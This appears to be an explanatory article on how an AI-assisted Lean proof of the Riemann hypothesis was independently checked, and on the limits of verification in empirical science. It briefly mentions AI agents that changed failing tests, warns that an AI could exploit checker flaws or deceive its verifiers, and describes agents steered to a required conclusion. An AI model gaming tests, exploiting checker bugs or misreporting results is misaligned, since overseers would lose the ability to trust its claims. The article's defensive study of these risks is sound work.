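| con-leche, newest version | Export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36 | Export | Declined | – |
| Lean's official kernel | Export | No verdict yet | Still running |

If a step had depended on a bug in the official kernel, nanoda or con-leche would have rejected the proof unless both had bugs that let the same step through. The false Collatz disproof in July got past two checkers this way. Using several checkers was particularly useful here because, according to Maier, some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual front-end checks and leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

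The two checkers that declined were older versions that did not support a data type used in the proof, in which an element can contain a function that returns more elements of the same type. They stopped with a code that means "cannot process", which is different from rejecting the proof because of an error. Skipping the unfamiliar part and reporting a pass would have been far worse. The newest con-leche supports the type, and by the next day con-ron had accepted the proof too.

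Lean4lean first stopped before finishing five files because it reached its limit on the number of computing steps. Sutherland raised the limit and reran them, and they passed. Raising the limit lets the checker run longer but doesn't change which proof steps it accepts as valid, unlike changing a test after it failed, as the AI agents did.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier writes that the official kernel's runs on the full export had still not produced a result on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard was waiting for the comparator run. Another volunteer may have finished a run sooner. The same kernel had already accepted every compiled file, so the pending run was mostly extra protection against tampering.

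### One export from dozens of computers

Compiling a Lean file runs code inside it, and code from an AI could in principle interfere with the computer checking it. The export avoids this problem because it is a list of definitions and proof terms, about 62 gigabytes unpacked, that a checker reads as data without running any of Alpöge's code.

Lean still had to run that code to produce the export. If hostile code had altered the export while Lean was writing it, the altered version would still have had to pass all the checkers as a valid proof of the right theorem. The checkers examine every step, and the comparison uses a statement file that somebody else built from Mathlib alone. Sutherland's copy of that file had the same digital fingerprint as one published by another project.

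Dozens of people compiled the archive and obtained the same export, one of them in a sandbox cut off from the network and the rest of the machine. Repeating a build does little to rule out a kernel bug, but it protects against a memory fault, a tampered installation or a false report from one person, because any of these would probably have given someone a different file.

It also means readers don't have to take Anthropic's word for the result. The company had gone public the day before the announcement, so it had an interest in good news. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and Breitner had written con-leche with Claude. This is a weakness for anyone who worries that Claude itself might deceive them. But Sutherland published the files, their fingerprints and the commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the check without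 an AI agent. Con-leche needs about half that much memory.

### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter version called *grh-lean*. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant to be easier to read. At 1,000 lines a day, the compact edition would take 76 days to read and the original almost 48 years.

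Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition the next day. All 794 modules compiled, and the axiom list was the same. Comparator, in its strictest mode, matched the five statements and ran six kernels: two versions of Lean's own, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. All six accepted the proof, and the run took five hours. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

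Sernau's version is a rewrite of Alpöge's proof, so it isn't independent evidence the way a second proof by another route would be. It does make a hidden trick less likely, because the trick would have had to survive the rewrite and fit in far less code.

The two versions use different releases of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions match but some lower-level ones differ, and said that nobody had formally checked whether the two sets were equivalent. So, strictly speaking, the shorter proof doesn't confirm exactly the same theorem. The practical risk is small, because each version passed its checks against the Mathlib release it uses.

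### A theorem that nobody can yet explain

None of these results shows why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's note describes the mathematics only in fragments, and he wrote that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. One specialist told Quanta Magazine, in *Transformation*, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

People have started to work out the structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

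1. Certain weighted sums over prime powers up to *x* exceed their expected size by no more than roughly √*x*, throughout long ranges of *x*.
2. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push such a sum over that limit, so there is no such zero.
3. The remaining zeros lie symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2, so there are none to the left of the line either.

Volunteers had Lean check the last two steps separately, assuming the first. Those two steps use fairly familiar methods, and the first is the difficult one. For the first step, Alpöge adapts a method that Stepanov used for a similar problem about curves over finite fields. Stepanov's method needs polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it through a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn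 one highly symmetric function into another.

By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft explanation for the zeta function with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the first step to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. That step has a complete proof in Lean, but the draft shows that people were still far from being able to write one out.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The first, on the equations for fluids without friction, had a readable proof and a Lean version. The paper for the second, on the Navier-Stokes equations, still needed proper writing, but its strategy was clear and followed a route experts had expected to work. Alpöge's proof came last. Tao expected it to take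 some time to digest, but saw an advantage in having a human author to ask. That advantage is smaller when the author is still learning the argument too.

Aaronson bet that the proof would stand, but warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false. He saw no sign of that here, and noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one had been withdrawn. That record is encouraging but short. Of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, 432 had no Lean code, and all three withdrawn papers were among them. If Lean code made no difference, all three would still fall in that group about 21% of the time. The agreement between separately written checkers is much stronger evidence than this record that Alpöge's theorem is true.

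Aaronson also thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he expects to take years. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, Alpöge had not yet produced one. But this disagreement is about what to call a proof and what mathematics is for, and someone who accepts their definition can still use the Lean result as a reason to believe the hypothesis.

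Another attempt at the same problem had the opposite strengths. Readers could examine its ideas and say where they thought the argument went wrong, but they had no machine check of whether it was right. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted this attempt, a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems, which they had found with the help of AI models.

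## From a passing program to a claim about the world

Lean could settle the Riemann hypothesis because a proof consists entirely of steps that a machine can check. Most scientific claims also depend on facts outside the computer, which no proof checker can verify. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) draw this contrast for physics in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*. An agent working on a proof can try bold steps because Lean will reject any that fail. Physics data analysis has no comparable tool, its results can only be probably right, and people often discover mistakes in hindsight.

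People who call a scientific result "verified" may have any of three questions in mind. The table applies them to a computer model that predicts how long a groundwater pollutant takes to reach a well.

| Question | Usual name | In the groundwater model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what its author intended? | Verification | The program solves the chosen flow equation correctly |
| Does the model fit the world? | Validation | Water in this rock really follows that equation |
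| Do the data mean what people take them to mean? | No standard name | Readings from a few wells represent the whole area |

Mutation testing, manufactured solutions and second programs help with verification. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argued that people can verify code with high confidence, and that validation is the main obstacle to reliable predictions.

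Data can mislead even when they were recorded correctly. According to the climate science site RealClimate, most of the "observations" used to test climate models are built from many raw readings, with statistical models to fill gaps and correct for outside influences. If a climate model's output doesn't match these observations, the error could be in the model or in the observations.

Repeating the analysis doesn't settle these questions. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) proposes a six-level scale for AI-assisted analyses. At the top level, independent researchers have rebuilt the whole analysis with several AI agents and obtained results within the original authors' published margins. Barnes warns that even these results may not describe the universe correctly, because the observations may be corrupt or the agents may all have introduced the same bug.

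### A false claim with nothing wrong in the code

Suppose a research funder receives 1,000 proposals. Reviewers rate half of them as original and half as rigorous, and the two ratings are unrelated. The funder prefers proposals with both qualities.

| Proposal | Submitted | Share funded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and rigorous | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Original only | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Rigorous only | 250 | 40% | 100 |
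| Neither | 250 | 10% | 25 |

The funder publishes ratings only for the 425 proposals it funded. An AI agent analyses the published file and claims that original proposals are less likely to be rigorous. In the file, 200 of the 300 original proposals are rigorous (67%), compared with 100 of the other 125 (80%). A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The agent's work passes every test. A recount from the file and a separately written program both give the same percentages, and the number of rows matches the funder's list. The tests reject every mutant. Randomly shuffling the "original" labels makes the gap disappear, as it should. The previous year's file also shows the gap, because the funder chose proposals in the same way.

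The claim is still false. Of the 500 original proposals submitted, 250 were rigorous, and so were 250 of the 500 that weren't original. The gap appears in the file because a proposal that wasn't original usually had to be rigorous to get funded.

Checking the claim on the rejected proposals would misleadingly seem to confirm it, because 25% of the original ones are rigorous, compared with 40% of the others. The connection between originality and rigor disappears only when somebody combines the two groups.

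All these checks would have passed whether or not original proposals were less rigorous in general, so their combined likelihood ratio for this error is 1. They do support a narrower claim about funded proposals. To find the mistake, someone has to ask how proposals got into the file.

### Whether anyone can verify a model of nature

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They were concerned about models that governments use to make public decisions, such as whether a site in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste for thousands of years.

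Naomi Oreskes and her coauthors use "verify" to mean showing that a model is true. They think this is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the definitions and rules can affect the result. Their example is the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains and the speaker goes out, the reason may be a family emergency that the statement didn't allow for. If the speaker stays home and works on the paper, it may still be sunny. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions came true is the same mistake as concluding that it is raining because the speaker stayed home.

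More than one model can also fit the same data. In a simple aquifer (a layer of rock that holds water), the steady water levels depend on how fast rain refills the aquifer relative to how easily water moves through the rock. If a model sets both at twice their true values, the errors cancel and it still predicts every water level correctly. But it has twice as much water flowing through the rock, so it predicts that a pollutant will reach a well in half the true time.

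Modellers often adjust a model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues objected that the model usually does badly on the test and the modellers then adjust it again, so the data they had kept for testing no longer provide an independent test. They cited a review of five models whose predictions had been compared with later events, and none of the five had predicted accurately.

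Their argument shows that no test can prove a model true, but they acknowledged that the same holds for every scientific hypothesis. The argument does not settle how strong the evidence for a model can be. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, applied Mayo's theory of severe testing to simulations and argued that the theory could significantly improve how scientists evaluate them. Comparing water levels is not a severe test of the two doubled values in the aquifer model, because it could never reveal that they are wrong. Measuring the flow of a spring fed by the aquifer probably would, because the model predicts twice the true flow.

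Oreskes and colleagues also wrote in a note that success under a variety of conditions provides important support for a model and that failures help show its limits. They objected mainly to words that imply more than this. Ecologists continued the dispute over words. Rykiel (1996) found that some authors called validation essential, others called it impossible, and others said that one can only show a model to be invalid.

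### A ladder of checks

In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues rank the checks available to AI research systems on eight rungs. They rank them by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

| Rung | What decides | AI system that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof assistant | DeepSeek-Prover, which writes formal proofs |
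| 2 | Tests that run the result | FunSearch, which runs each program a language model proposes and scores it |
| 3 | A physical experiment or a simulator | CAMEO, which chooses its next materials experiment from the last measurement |
| 4 | Cited sources | Deep-research agents, which search the literature and write reports |
| 5 | A substitute measure, such as a benchmark score | AI Scientist-v2, which scores its own experiments to decide what to try next |
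| 6 | An expert's judgement | Systems in which a scientist reviews the agent's work |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or their logs | Groups of agents that debate or vote |
| 8 | A model's opinion | CycleResearcher, whose papers a companion model reviews |

Many systems depend on the lower rungs. Of the 26 systems and studies that Ding and colleagues examined in detail, 16 used a language model as a reviewer and only two reported a test in a laboratory or in real use. They found nine systems that plan their next step from their own results without human help, but only one of these, CAMEO, had outside validation of that process. CAMEO dates from 2020, before research agents used language models.

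Ding and colleagues stress that a rung applies to a check on a particular claim, so one system or paper can be on several rungs. A theorem-proving system is on the top rung for its proof, but only on the fifth or eighth for the claim that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. If a program finds an equation that predicts new data well, the prediction is on the second rung, but the claim that the equation is a law of nature is not, because many other equations could fit the same data. The danger is that readers will trust a less-tested claim because it appears beside a well-tested one. In the funding example, the percentages are on the second rung, while the claim about proposals in general has no check at all.

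The order of the rungs can mislead anyone interested in claims about the world. A formal proof that a program solves its flow equation would be on the top rung but provide no evidence that the groundwater obeys that equation, while a measurement two rungs lower would provide some. The placement of some checks is also uncertain. The survey's main text puts AI models trained to judge answers on the fifth rung, but an appendix lists them on the second.

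Even a physical experiment needs interpretation. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a ladder that varies by field. In mathematics, a proof accepted by a trusted checker can be enough to claim a theorem. In biology, a result from cells in a dish doesn't justify a claim about patients, however carefully somebody tested the analysis code.

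### Right answers with wrong explanations

An explanation matters because people use it to predict what will happen under new conditions. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) studied AI agents that reached a correct result but explained it with incorrect physics.

The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon leaves a long, straight track of light, while an electron produces a compact shower of particles. One measure known to work is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one. When the particle passed 10 metres from the detector, this share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

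Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 20 times and two Gemini 2.5 models four times each, with different amounts of guidance. None of Claude's five runs without hints settled on the known measure. When the instructions included the formula, all five runs used it correctly and warned that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrived per event.

In seven of the 28 runs, the agent's result held up on the data it presented, but the run also contained evidence against the agent's explanation.

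| Runs | Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Three by Claude Opus 4.6 | Electron light arrives in a sharper first burst | In the first nanosecond at 10 m, the muon share was higher |
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | The muon's long track spreads its light over 10 to 15 ns | The spread at 10 m was 6.7 ns, barely more than the electron's 6.5 ns |
| One by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Electron light is more spread out at every distance | Muon light was more spread out at 20 and 25 m |
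| One by Gemini 2.5 Pro | The geometry of muon light makes it more spread out | Electron light was more spread out at 10 m |
| One by Gemini 2.5 Flash | The muon's long track makes its light more spread out | Electron light was more spread out at 25 m |

The three runs in the top row all made the mistake of counting the photons that arrived in the first quarter of each event's own duration. If most of the photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and the last arrives after 12, the first quarter lasts 3 nanoseconds and contains only some of them. A single late photon arriving after 100 nanoseconds would extend the first quarter to 25 nanoseconds, which would then contain nearly all of them. Electron events had about eight times as many photons at 10 metres, so they were more likely to include a late one. The measure did separate the particles at that distance, but mostly because it reflected the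 number of photons. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were similar, the difference disappeared.

Eulig proposes a regime-shift test for such explanations:

1. Write down the agent's explanation.
2. Derive a prediction with a direction, such as "muon light is more spread out", for conditions the agent did not use to support the explanation.
3. Find existing data for those conditions or run the simulation again.
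4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the explanation before anyone accepts the claim.

This test caught the four explanations about spread. To catch the other three, Eulig recalculated the result with the known measure, which is possible only if somebody already knows a good one. Eulig designed both tests after labelling the runs, so catching all seven doesn't show how many new cases the tests would catch.

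The regime-shift test can refute an explanation but cannot confirm one. If a correct explanation always predicts the right direction and a wrong one does so half the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability that the explanation is correct from 0.5 to only 0.67. Passes under three unrelated conditions would raise it from 0.5 to 0.89. Predicting the size of an effect is a stronger test than predicting its direction. In the run where Claude predicted a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, the direction was correct at 10 metres and only the size was wrong.

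The test can also reject a correct prediction because of noise. Each run simulated only 50 events of each kind at each distance. In the last run in the table, electron light was more spread out at 25 metres, but when Eulig combined data from all the runs, the order reversed and matched the predicted direction. Anyone using the test should simulate enough events to tell a real failure from chance.

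The study covers one simulation and three older models, and only Eulig labelled the runs. It shows that this kind of failure occurs, but not how common it is.

### Using agents to look for refutations

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that researchers should use agents mainly to look for ways a claim could fail. When an agent writes software, tests rule out many of its wrong attempts. When it analyses a fixed dataset, it can keep changing which people to include or which factors to adjust for, and each change can produce another plausible result. Ruling out the wrong results usually takes new measurements from an experiment whose outcome would differ under rival explanations.

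To show how easily an agent can find support for a conclusion, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same data from a US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The table shows the two agents' results in the same units.

| Instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
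|---|---|---|
| Find a connection | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no connection | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Each agent reached the conclusion it had been told to reach. But their results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small connection.

Fa and Culjak's own proposal also has this problem. An agent told to refute a claim can do so by choosing a weak test. A failure to find an effect counts against the claim only if the test would probably have found the effect if it existed.

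Fa and Culjak recommend that every agent-assisted claim based on existing data come with the best available attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took too long, but an agent that can produce an analysis quickly can also try to refute one quickly. Journals could require a runnable copy of the analysis and encourage reviewers to have their own agents try to refute its main claim. Fa and Culjak would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

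POPPER, a system from 2025, automates part of this work. Its agents work out what else should be true if a hypothesis holds and test those consequences one after another. POPPER converts each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect, and multiplies the e-values together. If there is no effect, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The agent can therefore stop testing as soon as the product reaches 20 and still keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

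POPPER did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but so far it has analysed only existing databases. Its error limit accounts for chance but not for how the data were selected. Given several years of the funder's published files, it could correctly conclude that the gap was not due to chance and still support the false claim about proposals in general. Ratings for all 1,000 proposals would refute that claim.

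### Selection and hidden data in physics

Researchers in some sciences cannot run the experiment they need. Cosmologists, for example, have only one universe to observe and cannot restart it under different conditions. Physicists have developed other safeguards that Grosso and colleagues want AI agents to use. An agent would develop and adjust its analysis only on simulated data and keep the real observations for the final test, so that it cannot fit the analysis to chance patterns in them.

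In a simulation, physicists know the correct answer because they chose it. But a program that learns to recognise a particle in simulated data may be relying on a quirk of the simulation. Such a program would pass every test on simulated data and fail on real data. Physicists therefore also run negative controls, which use real data where they expect no effect, although that expectation could be wrong. No one can fully test a method on a phenomenon that nobody has yet observed.

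Physicists also work with selected samples. The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and a fast automatic system decides which to keep and permanently discards the rest. Grosso and colleagues explain that imperfect selection is acceptable if physicists know how it works. A program that recognises 60% of the particles of interest needs more data than one that recognises 80%, but its results can be just as valid if the analysis uses the correct percentage. If the program performs differently in the simulation and in the real detector, the percentage can be wrong, which biases the result.

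The same correction would fix the analysis of research proposals. If the funder also published the share of each group it funded, the agent could divide 200 by 0.8, 100 by 0.4 and 25 by 0.1. Each gives 250, so the agent would recover the original numbers and find no connection between originality and rigour.
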